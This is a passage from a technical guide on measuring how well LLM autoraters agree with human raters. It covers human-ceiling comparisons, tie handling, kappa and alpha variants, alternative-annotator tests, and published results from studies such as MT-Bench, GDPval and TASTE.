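*M-GATE* reports that the average score of its three model judges correlated at 0.78 with the average score of three people, "at least as high as" the 0.71 between individual people. But averaging three people's scores removes much of their noise. If the raters are interchangeable, the Spearman–Brown formula gives an expected correlation of 3 × 0.71 / (1 + 2 × 0.71), or 0.88, between the averages of two separate human panels of three, which is well above the judges' 0.78.

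*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied the held-out test to three existing software engineering data sets. In the first, three people rated each of 1,163 code summaries. In the second, six people rated 400 commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe a change, on how well they explain what changed and why. In the third, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. The model judge for each data set was the one that had done best in the original study. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

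| Ratings | Judge with pooled label | People with each other | Held-out person with pooled label | Judge's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary content, Java | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Summary content, Python | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Summary conciseness, Java | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Summary conciseness, Python | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Summary fluency, Java | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
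| Summary fluency, Python | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Commit message: what changed | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Commit message: why | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Code readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

The last column is the held-out person's agreement minus the judge's. The held-out person is ahead in every row, although the readability gap is not statistically significant. The usual comparison, between the first two columns of figures, puts the judge ahead of people on the reasons for a commit and on readability. He and colleagues also compared the judge with one person at a time, without pooling. People were ahead on all nine in that comparison too, and only the readability gap was not statistically significant.

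Newer models didn't do consistently better. He et al. tried Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two methods that combine ratings from several AI agents. Each beat the original judge in at most four of the nine rows. The researchers reused the original studies' prompts word for word, so prompts written for the newer models might have narrowed the gap. All three data sets use absolute ratings of code-related text, so the results may not carry over to side-by-side ratings of chatbot answers.

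### Disputed items flatter it again

Researchers sometimes look separately at the items people disagree on and find that the autorater does better on them than people do. Much of this advantage can come from choosing items on which people disagree.

In the invented example with 80% accuracy, human agreement is 33% on the pairs where three people split two to one, because only one of the three possible pairings of people agrees. A fourth person, whose ratings weren't used to select these pairs, agrees with the majority 68% of the time. The fourth person is no more accurate than the others, and these pairs are no harder than average, since the splits arose by chance.

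Holding out each rater in turn doesn't help here, because the average agreement is still 33%. When the dissenter is held out, the other two both disagree with them, so agreement is zero. When either of the others is held out, the remaining two are split, which counts as half. A fair test has to use one group of people to find the disputed pairs and another to measure agreement on them.

He and colleagues found both effects in real data. On the 200 commit messages whose reasons people disagreed about most, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, while people's agreement with one another was 0.40. A held-out person scored 0.57, which shrank GPT-4's lead to 0.06, and that was not significant. When three of the six raters chose the disputed messages and the other three supplied the comparison, the lead was 0.03. GPT-4 kept a small but significant lead of 0.07 when compared with one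 person at a time.

The selection effect was larger for the content of code summaries. On the most disputed summaries, GPT-4-turbo led the held-out person by 0.43 in both Java and Python. He and colleagues then put a person in the judge's place and used the other two raters' disagreement to identify the disputed summaries. The person led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. On the same summaries and against the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30.

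Comparing an autorater with human raters only on undisputed items favours the humans, because their agreement on those items is perfect by definition. When only the other raters' ratings determined which commit messages were undisputed, a held-out rater's agreement fell from 1.00 to 0.93 on what changed and to 0.76 on why. GPT-4's agreement was still significantly lower than both figures.

In every row of the table, people failed to reach high agreement on more than a third of the items. He and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of human agreement and leaving disputed items to human reviewers.

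The proposed Human-Ceiling Agreement gives a single number for cases that need one. It is 0 for a scorer that picks ratings at random, in the proportions people use them, and 1 for a judge whose scores are as close to people's ratings as those ratings are to one another. The more people's agreement on an item exceeds the random scorer's, the more that item counts. If three people rate one item 5, 5, 5 and another 1, 3, 5, the first gets a high weight and the second gets none. On this measure, GPT-4 scored 0.87 on the reasons for a commit, and GPT-4-turbo scored 0.57 on the content of Java summaries. The measure treats all steps on the scale as equal, but the steps on a seven-point scale may not be equal.

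### When several ratings are defensible

People may also disagree because more than one rating is reasonable. One answer about a refund might be shorter and the other more thorough, so a careful rater could defend either "about the same" or "slightly better". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy.

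When raters find more than one label acceptable but must choose one, people and models may choose differently. If a person and the autorater both find 0 and +1 acceptable, but the person writes 0 and the autorater writes +1, the team records a disagreement between two raters who hold the same view. Collecting more single-label ratings doesn't solve the problem. If half the raters call a comment toxic and half don't, they may really disagree, or they may all find both answers reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single choices can't distinguish such cases unless the instructions tell raters what to do when they are in doubt.

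This can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight models on 11 rating tasks, and the clearest example was toxicity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when the models were measured against people's single choices. When they were measured against all the ratings people would have accepted, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to filter out were 30% less consistent with people's. The existing data contained only single choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted a second answer, using a range based on how models behaved. The result therefore shows how badly the usual method can fail, but the study doesn't establish how often this happens.

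The simplest remedy is to tell raters what to do when they are undecided. The chatbot team could add one line to the instructions for both the people and the autorater: "If you could reasonably argue for either answer, choose 'about the same'." The team could also ask people to mark every label they would accept, as well as their single choice. This takes more effort, but Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both kinds of rating for only 100 items worked almost as well as collecting both for every item.

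### How readily people call ties

Some raters choose the tie option far more often than others. Among the 15 painting experts, tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Some of the spread may come from the paintings, since each group of five experts judged a different category. Experts who called more ties tended to agree less with the group, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that excessive ties hide real differences in quality.

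Averages can hide this variation. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports tie rates of 15.9% for three experts and 13.9% for five crowdworkers who rated the same news summaries, and concludes that both groups understood ties in much the same way. But these are group figures, and the researchers derived the ties by converting absolute ratings into pairs, so the rates are weak evidence of how readily any one person would choose "tie". Tie rates also depend on the rating format. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), people produced the most ties when they simply compared two translations side by side, and the fewest when they marked the errors in each translation separately.

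These habits limit how often the autorater can agree with people. It called 30 of the 200 invented pairs ties, so it can match a person who never calls ties on at most 170 pairs (85%), even if the two never disagree about a winner. The team should check each person's tie rate before attributing a mismatch to the autorater. Defining "about the same" and discussing a few worked examples before the rating starts should bring people's ratings closer together.

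Another option is to add a tie-breaker question, as in the *SAM Audio* study, where people scored both outputs and then always had to say which they preferred. Shi and colleagues report that this increased agreement between raters and widened the gap between the two scores by about 0.15 points on a five-point scale. They advise against asking the question only after equal scores, because people might start giving unequal scores to avoid it, though they didn't test this. However, the instructions they reproduce describe the question as a follow-up to equal scores and include "Can't decide" as an answer.

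A tie-breaker question shouldn't replace the tie option when the aim is to find out whether two systems are comparable. The team can ask for the signed score first, then ask every rater which answer they would pick if they had to, and store the score and the pick separately. If people rate 30 pairs "about the same" and their forced picks split 16 to 14, the ties look genuine. If the picks split 25 to 5 in favour of the old system, people can see a small difference that didn't show up in their scores.

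## Calculating agreement between autorater and humans

Once people and the autorater have judged the same pairs, the team has to measure how well their verdicts match. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, lists nine common measures, from a plain agreement rate to several kinds of correlation. Each leaves out some kind of disagreement, so the same verdicts can show good agreement on one measure and mediocre agreement on another.

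### Three agreement rates from one table

Suppose one person and the autorater both judge 100 comparisons that are separate from the 200 pairs. A win means the new system's answer was better.

| | Autorater: loss | Autorater: tie | Autorater: win | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person: loss | 30 | 2 | 8 | 40 |
| Person: tie | 8 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Person: win | 6 | 2 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 44 | 8 | 48 | 100 |

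Exact agreement is the share of pairs on the diagonal: 30 + 4 + 32 = 66%.

In another 20 pairs, one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner. If each of these pairs counts as half an agreement, the agreement rate rises to 66 + 10 = 76%.

The team could also drop every pair that either rater called a tie. That leaves 76 pairs, and the raters agree on 62 of them, or 82%.

The same verdicts therefore give an agreement of 66%, 76% or 82%, depending on how ties are counted. The 82% figure covers only the pairs where both raters picked a winner, so it leaves out the autorater's main weakness, which is that it picked a winner in 16 of the 20 pairs the person called ties. That weakness matters to a team that wants to know whether two systems are comparable. The 76% figure includes those pairs but gives half credit whenever only one rater calls a tie. Under that rule, an autorater that answered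 "tie" every time would score 60%, because it would match the person's 20 ties and get half credit for the other 80 pairs. An agreement figure means little without an explanation of how ties were counted.

Exact agreement on the full seven-point scale is a strict test, so researchers often also count scores within one point of each other as agreement. This is much easier to achieve, since two raters choosing scores uniformly at random would land within one point of each other 39% of the time. It also treats all one-point differences alike, even though a step from 0 to +1 can turn a tie into a win, unlike a step from +1 to +2.

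Human graders don't always agree with each other either. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a test of reasoning about German law, cites an earlier experiment in which 23 graders marked 15 law exams on a scale of 0 to 18. Only 42% of the grades were within one point of that exam's average.

### Allowing for chance

Two raters will agree on some pairs by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that luck would produce, given how often each rater uses each label:

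kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the invented table, the person labels 40% of pairs as losses and the autorater labels 44% as losses. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would be "loss" on 0.40 × 0.44 = 17.6% of pairs. The same calculation gives 1.6% for ties and 19.2% for wins, so the agreement expected by chance is 38.4%. The observed agreement is 66%, so kappa is (0.66 − 0.384) / (1 − 0.384) = 0.45, which is a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

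Plain kappa penalizes a near miss as much as a reversed verdict, while weighted kappa gives a near miss partial credit. With linear weights on this three-label scale, a near miss gets half credit, so observed agreement is the 76% given earlier. Expected agreement also rises, to 50.8%, because some near misses occur by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.508) / (1 − 0.508) = 0.51. Quadratic weights give a near miss three-quarters credit, which raises kappa to 0.56, so a paper that reports "weighted kappa" should specify the weights. An autorater that always output "tie" would score zero on all three versions of kappa.

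Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha calculates expected disagreement by pooling everyone's ratings and matching them at random. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, explains that alpha can handle any number of raters and missing ratings, so it suits a project where six people each rate only some of the pairs. If all disagreements count equally, alpha is 0.45 on the invented table, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

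The ordinal version of alpha counts larger disagreements more heavily, but researchers don't all calculate it the same way. *SHOE* (2026), which proposes a measure for image recognition, uses the squared number of steps between two labels. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) instead uses the number of ratings that fall between them, so a step counts for more where there are many ratings. Both methods give 0.56 on the invented table. They could differ more on a seven-point scale where most scores are near one end.

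The second of those papers also gives the usual thresholds for alpha, which are above 0.667 for tentative conclusions and above 0.80 for strong ones. The invented autorater would fail to meet either threshold. Many groups of people would also fail to meet either, including several of the human panels that rated code summaries and commit messages. James notes that researchers don't universally accept such cut-offs, and the human ceiling on the same items is a better standard.

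### When nearly every label is the same

Kappa and alpha can be very low even when two raters almost always agree. Suppose the team asks whether each of 100 answers invents a refund policy. The person and the autorater both say no for 90 answers and yes for 2, and each flags 4 answers that the other doesn't.

They agree on 92 answers. But each says no 94% of the time, so chance alone would give 88.7% agreement, and kappa is only 0.29. Gwet's AC1 uses a different estimate of chance agreement:

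expected agreement = sum of p × (1 − p) over all labels / (number of labels − 1)

Here p is the average share of ratings that use the label. The estimate is 11.3% for the refund question, so AC1 is 0.91. AC2 is a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses. On the table of 100 comparisons, where wins and losses are balanced, AC2 with linear weights is 0.51, the same as weighted kappa.

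Some researchers avoid kappa when one label dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out of its main results because its validation sets are deliberately lopsided. On one of them, annotators initially agreed on 49 of 50 items. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) keeps kappa and alpha but, for the same reason, reports raw agreement beside them. Raw agreement and kappa can differ substantially. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* mentions a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

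The low kappa does reflect a real weakness in the autorater, though. In the refund example, it found only 2 of the 6 invented policies that the person found. If the team's purpose is to catch invented policies, the kappa of 0.29 is a fairer description than 0.91. The best remedy is to publish the table of counts, which has only four numbers here and lets readers see the problem.

### Leniency and rank correlation

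An autorater can rank answers in the same order as a person without giving any of them the same score. For example, a person might give five answers absolute ratings of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, while the autorater gives them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7.

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Agreement within one point | 100% |
| Mean signed difference | +1.00 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.80 |
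| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.83 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 |
| Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlation | 1.00 |

The mean signed difference is the average of the autorater's score minus the person's score. It detects leniency directly, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. Nagl and colleagues' main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, graded legal answers from 0 to 100. Its average score was within 0.01 points of the human average, but its typical error on a single answer was 10.8 points. A team should also report the mean absolute difference, which ignores the direction of each error.

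The three correlations ignore leniency altogether. Pearson's measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's does the same for ranks, so it doesn't assume that the steps on the scale are equal. Kendall's tau compares the items two at a time:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Absolute ratings contain many equal scores, which this formula doesn't handle well. The common variant tau-b adjusts the denominator for them.

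The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between answers. Two forms are easy to confuse. Both start from a breakdown of the variation into a part between answers (A), a part between raters (R) and a remainder (E), each expressed as a mean square. For k raters and n answers:

consistency = (A − E) / (A + (k − 1) × E)

absolute agreement = (A − E) / (A + (k − 1) × E + k × (R − E) / n)

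Only the second form includes the differences between raters, so only that form falls when one rater is more lenient. *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make charts, says it reports absolute agreement but prints the consistency formula. Under that formula, the lenient autorater above would get a perfect score. A paper's formula is worth checking because the stated name may be wrong.

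Whether leniency matters depends on how the team uses the scores. If customers see only answers that score at least 5, leniency causes a real error, because the person passes two of the five answers and the autorater passes three. Nagl and colleagues therefore measured agreement at the legal pass mark separately. Their judge's correlation with the human average was 0.76, and its kappa for pass or fail was 0.60.

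If the team only wants the difference between two systems, it doesn't matter if the autorater scores every response one point higher than humans do. Average human ratings of 4.2 and 4.5 would become 5.2 and 5.5, and the gap would still be 0.3. The gap can change if humans already give some responses a 7, because the autorater can't give them an 8. It can also change if the autorater is more lenient to one system than to the other, for example because it overrates long answers and one system writes longer ones.

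For side-by-side scores, by contrast, a positive mean signed difference means that the autorater favours the new system more than people do. This bias does not cancel out, so it directly affects the result. If losses, ties and wins count as −1, 0 and +1 in the table of 100 comparisons, the person's average is 0 and the autorater's is +0.04, a small bias towards the new system.

### Agreement on answers and agreement on systems

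An autorater that is often wrong about individual comparisons may still be right about which system is better. In the table of 100 comparisons, the autorater agrees with the person on only 66. But if each tie counts as half a win, the new system's win rate is 50% by the person's ratings and 52% by the autorater's, because most of the autorater's mistakes in one direction are offset by mistakes in the other.

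Conversely, when two systems are close, an autorater can agree with people on most pairs and still rank the systems differently. Suppose people judge 200 pairs, and the baseline wins 94, the new system wins 90 and 16 are ties. The autorater gives the same verdict on 190 pairs but turns ten of the baseline's wins into wins for the new system. Agreement is 95% and kappa is 0.91, both excellent, but the autorater puts the new system ahead by 100 wins to 84, whereas people had it behind by 90 to 94.

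Researchers often measure agreement by having people and the autorater each rank a set of systems, then computing Kendall's tau between the two rankings. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) did this for five judges and nine systems, with about 4,000 comparisons per judge and human votes as the reference. Two judges had a tau of 0.889, two had 0.667 and one had 0.167. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so these values correspond to 2, 6 and 15 pairs ordered differently from the human ranking. A majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.778, below that of the best two. The two cheapest judges also agreed with the voters better than two larger models from Anthropic did, though that doesn't necessarily make their verdicts more correct.

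Nine systems are too few to show why a judge's ranking went wrong. The study simulated judges with the same rates of ties and disagreement as the real ones, but placed the disagreements at random. Every real judge's tau, even the 0.167, fell within the range these simulations produced. A judge that consistently favours one company's models could have the same tau as one that makes unbiased mistakes.

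A high tau is easier to get when the systems are more varied. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on model judges of search results, warns that a judge may separate strong systems from weak ones and still fail to distinguish the best few. Nagl and colleagues found that five other judges ranked the 12 systems in nearly the same order as GPT-5.4-mini, with Spearman correlations of 0.92 to 0.97, although the judges differed in strictness. Those systems ranged from 38 to 69 points out of 100 on one part of the test, so much of the ordering was easy.

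Kendall's tau also gives a tiny difference between systems the same weight as a huge one. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, address this for machine translation. They start from pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that people and an automatic metric put in the same order, which is tau on a scale from 0 to 1. Their version replaces the yes-or-no verdict on each pair of systems with a p-value. A value near 0 means strong evidence that the first system is better, near 1 means strong evidence for the second, and 0.5 means no visible difference. Each pair of systems then contributes:

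1 − |human p-value − metric p-value|

Suppose people barely prefer the first of two systems, with a p-value of 0.45. If a metric's scores slightly favour the second, with a p-value of 0.55, the metric gets 0 under ordinary pairwise accuracy and 0.90 under the soft version. If its scores strongly favour the first, with a p-value of 0.01, it gets 1 under the ordinary version but only 0.56 under the soft one, because its scores indicate a clear winner when people have almost no preference. The second error matters more when a team is deciding whether two systems are comparable.

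The chatbot team has only two systems, so tau could only be +1 or −1. The team should instead compare the human win rate with the autorater's win rate on the same pairs, alongside the item-level agreement. If the autorater ranked eight other chatbots as people do, that would be weak evidence that it agrees with people about these two.

### Could the autorater replace one of the raters?

These statistics measure agreement but don't determine how much is enough. One option is to compare the autorater's kappa with the spread of kappas among people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first requires a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the human consensus, then checks whether the autorater's average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average. The models within that band had kappas between 0.781 and 0.816. The band is wider when human raters vary more, which makes it easier for an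 autorater to fall within it.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal test of whether a model represents a human panel as well as one of the panel's members does. The test needs a panel of at least three people.

1. Hold out one person.
2. For each item, measure how close the autorater's rating is to the remaining people's ratings, and how close the held-out person's rating is. For categories, closeness is the share of people with the same label. For numerical scores, it depends on the size of the differences.
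3. Calculate the share of items on which the autorater is at least as close as the held-out person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the autorater. Items where they are equally close count for both.
4. Test whether the autorater's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε. (This is a different ε from the tie threshold.)
5. Repeat for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The autorater passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

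The margin is there because a model is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.10 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.20 for experts. Experts get the largest margin because their time costs most, so the model gets the most leeway where the human standard is presumably highest. A larger margin makes the test easier for the model to pass, although Nagl and colleagues describe the expert margin as stricter.

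The choice of margin can decide whether the autorater passes, so the team should fix it before seeing the ratings. Suppose the team holds out one of its raters and checks, on 100 pairs, whether the autorater or the held-out rater is closer to the other raters. The autorater is at least as close on 75 pairs and the held-out rater on 80, with both counts including the 55 pairs where they are equally close. The autorater therefore trails by 5 percentage points. With a margin of 0.15, the p-value is about 0.07 and the autorater fails against this rater. With a margin of 0.20, the p-value is about 0.014 and the autorater passes, at least before the correction for several tests.

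Calderon and colleagues also average the autorater's shares from step 3 into an "advantage probability", which is useful for comparing autoraters because it doesn't depend on the margin. They prove that an autorater that always gave the majority label would score a perfect 1 when the labels are categories. The test therefore gives higher scores to autoraters that agree with the typical view, and one that agreed with a well-founded minority would do badly.

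The study tested six models from 2024 on ten data sets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one of the prompts. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts compare two conversations, and it is the data set most like the chatbot team's. GPT-4o matched the majority there 68% of the time and had an advantage probability of 0.77, but it didn't succeed against any of the three experts. Newer models may do better. On other data sets, adding four worked examples to the prompt often helped, and it allowed two models to pass on news summaries, where every model had previously failed.

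Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items. With the expert margin, most of the models that passed did so with fewer than 100 items, while a margin of 0.10 usually required 100 to 150. Nagl and colleagues had too few, with only 7 to 21 usable solutions for each of their five reviewers. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded against 60% of the reviewers on human-written answers, which counts as a pass, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 15% to 95%. In a variant that used the grade of the exam question's author as the reference, its success rate fell from 60% on human-written answers to zero on model-written ones. The zero may partly reflect a lack of data, since there were only 15 model-written answers, but it is still a reason to validate an autorater on the kind of text it will grade.

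### Testing without a shared panel

The alternative annotator test can only be used when it's known who gave each rating and each person gave a reasonable number of ratings. Crowdsourced data often meet neither requirement. In *ALTRA-TEST* (November 2026), Omar, Dror and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, remove these requirements. Of the 20 data sets they collected, 11 didn't meet the conditions of the existing tests.

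The AltRA-Test measures what happens to a panel's agreement when the autorater takes one seat. It draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human ratings for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for this all-human panel, replaces one rating per item with the autorater's and calculates alpha again. After several hundred repetitions, it checks whether the loss of agreement is reliably smaller than a margin. For panels of three, the margin is:

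allowed loss = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

If the alpha among human raters is 0.45, the mixed panel's alpha is allowed to be up to 0.055 lower. The autorater passes if the drop stays within the margin in about 95% of the repetitions.

Omar and colleagues chose the value of 0.1 from simulations in which they knew the right answer to every item. Six simulated people and one simulated model, each with a set amount of random error, chose among four labels. A good test should accept models that make fewer errors than the people and reject those that make more.

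| Items | More accurate models accepted | Less accurate models accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88% | under 5% |
| 150 | 94% | under 5% |
| 200 | 98% | under 5% |

The AltRA-Test accepted more good models than the alternative annotator test at the same rate of wrong acceptances. The results barely changed when each person rated only a few items. Tasks with two labels, or with fewer ratings per item, needed more items to reach the same reliability.

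One real data set, CIFAR-10H, had known answers. It contains small photographs that people sorted into ten categories. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt on it. Nine were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of those passed. None of the other 36 did.

Across all 20 data sets, current models with the default prompt passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set (35%). Using the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination raised this to 47%, but that figure is somewhat inflated because repeated attempts at the same data give a model more chances to pass by luck. The data set mattered more than the model. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on judging persuasiveness.

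The test needs at least three human ratings per item, about 100 items and a human alpha of at least 0.2. The minimum alpha matters because the margin grows as people disagree more. In the simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but it sometimes passed when alpha was lower. Most of the data sets in which people chose between AI outputs had a human alpha under 0.2, so the chatbot team should check the alpha of its own data before running the test. If it is too low, clearer instructions for the raters would help more than a better autorater.

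An autorater can also pass overall but match some of the raters poorly. On a data set about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed with all the raters pooled, but only Gemma-3-12B also passed separately in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

Neither test can detect a mistake that people and the autorater share, such as preferring a confident wrong answer. The tests also don't check whether the autorater's errors favour one system. The autorater that reversed ten verdicts out of 200 would very likely pass both tests, so the team still has to compare the two win rates.

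## How closely strong models agree with human raters

### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

The claim that a strong model agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other goes back to 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues) reported over 80% agreement between GPT-4 and human raters, excluding all ties.

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects such as writing, maths and coding. Six models answered them, and both GPT-4 and a group of 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers two at a time. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders. If it changed its mind after the swap, the researchers recorded a tie. These are the results for the first question in each conversation:

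| Agreement between | Ties counted | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Two raters answering at random | 33% | 50% |

Dropping ties removed 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. The 85% agreement rate therefore covers only pairs where the person named a winner and GPT-4 picked the same answer in both presentation orders, which are presumably the easier ones. On the follow-up questions, with ties counted, two people agreed slightly more often (67%) than GPT-4 and a person did (66%).

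An autorater such as GPT-4 can beat the human ceiling, agreeing with people more than they agree with each other, if it makes fewer random mistakes than a typical person. Suppose each person independently picks the better answer 89% of the time. Two people would then agree on about 80% of pairs, while a judge that was never wrong would agree with each of them on 89%.

The six models also differed widely in quality. LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, won at most 15.1% of its comparisons in any subject. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two models were most evenly matched and nearly 100% of the time when they were most unequal. Agreement on two versions of the same chatbot would probably be near the bottom of that range.

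Zheng and colleagues also showed people GPT-4's reasoning when they disagreed with it. People found the reasoning sensible in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some of them had probably made a careless mistake, but people can also abandon a sound judgement because they read a fluent explanation. The chatbot team should therefore collect all its human ratings before anyone sees the autorater's.

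Later results are less favorable. GPT-4o, a newer model, didn't succeed against any of the three MT-Bench experts in the alternative annotator test. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 and human voters picked the same winner 2,298 times and opposite winners 1,102 times. With ties dropped, they agreed 68% of the time, compared with the 87% Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 on an earlier sample of Chatbot Arena votes.

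This doesn't mean GPT-4.1 is a worse judge than GPT-4, because the 2023 procedure turned GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts into ties and then dropped them, which removed many of the harder pairs. GPT-4.1 received the answers in a random order and called only 4.25% of the single-turn comparisons ties, so most of its doubtful verdicts stayed in. The systems being compared may also have been closer in quality by 2025.

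The same study also tested a second method, which scores answers by the separate facts, or nuggets, they contain. This method reversed the human preference less often (817 times) but also matched it less often (1,862 times). With ties dropped, its agreement with human raters was 70%, hardly different from GPT-4.1's 68%, so it made fewer reversals mostly because it picked a winner less often.

### Grading professional work

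Grading GDPval, a test built from professional work tasks, is much more demanding than grading MT-Bench. A task takes an expert seven hours on average, and the result may be a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a video. Experts in the relevant occupation compare a model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which. Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, that makes the same comparisons.

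They score each verdict 0 if the professional's work is better, 0.5 for a tie and 1 if the model's work is better. With H for the human verdict and A for the automated one:

agreement = average of (1 − |H − A|)

This is the half-credit rule that gave 76% for the invented table of 100 comparisons. The automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Both figures compare one individual rating with another, so neither benefits from pooling ratings.

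A very bad grader can do well on this measure, so the gap of five points is less reassuring than it looks. According to Inspect Evals, an open collection of ready-to-run AI tests, OpenAI's leaderboard lists one version of GPT-5 with 31.9% wins and 2.7% ties, which leaves 65.4% losses. A grader that always preferred the professional's work, without opening any files, would get full credit for the losses and half credit for the ties, so its agreement would be about 67%. This calculation isn't in the GDPval paper.

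The real grader's 65.7% is an average over several models, so it isn't directly comparable with that 67%. The lazy grader would do worse on a stronger model. On Claude Opus 4.1, which lost 52.4% of its comparisons, it would score 52.4% plus half the tie rate. On a weaker model that lost 90% of the time, it would score at least 90%. Patwardhan and colleagues find that agreement is highest for the least capable models, both between experts and between experts and the grader. They explain that weak work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. Raters also agree more by chance when nearly every verdict is the same, which accounts for some of the higher agreement.

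Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa and alpha less suitable because their scores are ordinal, but weighted kappa can handle them and would be zero for the lazy grader. A table of counts for each model would be even better.

The agreement figure is also a poor measure of bias. If agreement is 65.7%, the average gap between the two verdicts is 0.343. The grader's half-win rate could therefore match the experts' or differ from it by up to 34 points.

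The Inspect Evals team's run suggests the difference may be substantial. They had GPT-5 do the tasks at its low reasoning setting and submitted the work to OpenAI's automated grader, which graded 219 of the 220 tasks three times each. The average score was 47.3%, give or take 6.2 points. Inspect Evals contrasts this with the official leaderboard's 31.9% for wins alone and 34.6% for wins plus ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives 33.3%, 14 points below the automated score.

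The two runs used different set-ups, so the grader may not account for the whole gap. OpenAI gave its models web search and its own code interpreter. Inspect Evals doesn't support that interpreter and provided ordinary command-line and Python tools instead, with a few software packages missing or replaced. GPT-5 may also have done better work in one of the runs. The Inspect Evals team published the files, so experts could settle the question by grading them.

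The grader also can't handle every task, because it has no internet access, runs only Python, lacks some fonts and processes non-speech audio poorly. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from the agreement figures for such reasons, so the 65.7% applies only to tasks that suit the grader. They still recommend human experts and call the automated grader a proxy.

### Judging research proposals

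Research proposals are harder to judge than finished work because nobody yet knows how the research will turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, about the same as guessing.

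Baig and colleagues filtered the researchers' preferences to get a usable standard. Agreement was 68% when the researcher reported strong confidence in the revised preference, and 83% when the researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart, although the 83% figure is based on fewer than 20 pairs. The final test applies both filters and also includes pairs of proposals written for different questions. It has 92 pairs, each labelled by one researcher.

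The 77% is a rough estimate because, for many pairs, no second researcher had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues instead took a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the original rater, and compared the two scores. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Both figures are well above the models' results.

All the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on general tests of AI agents. Being newer didn't help either, since Opus 5 came out after Fable 5. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ±10 points, so the ranking of the models means little.

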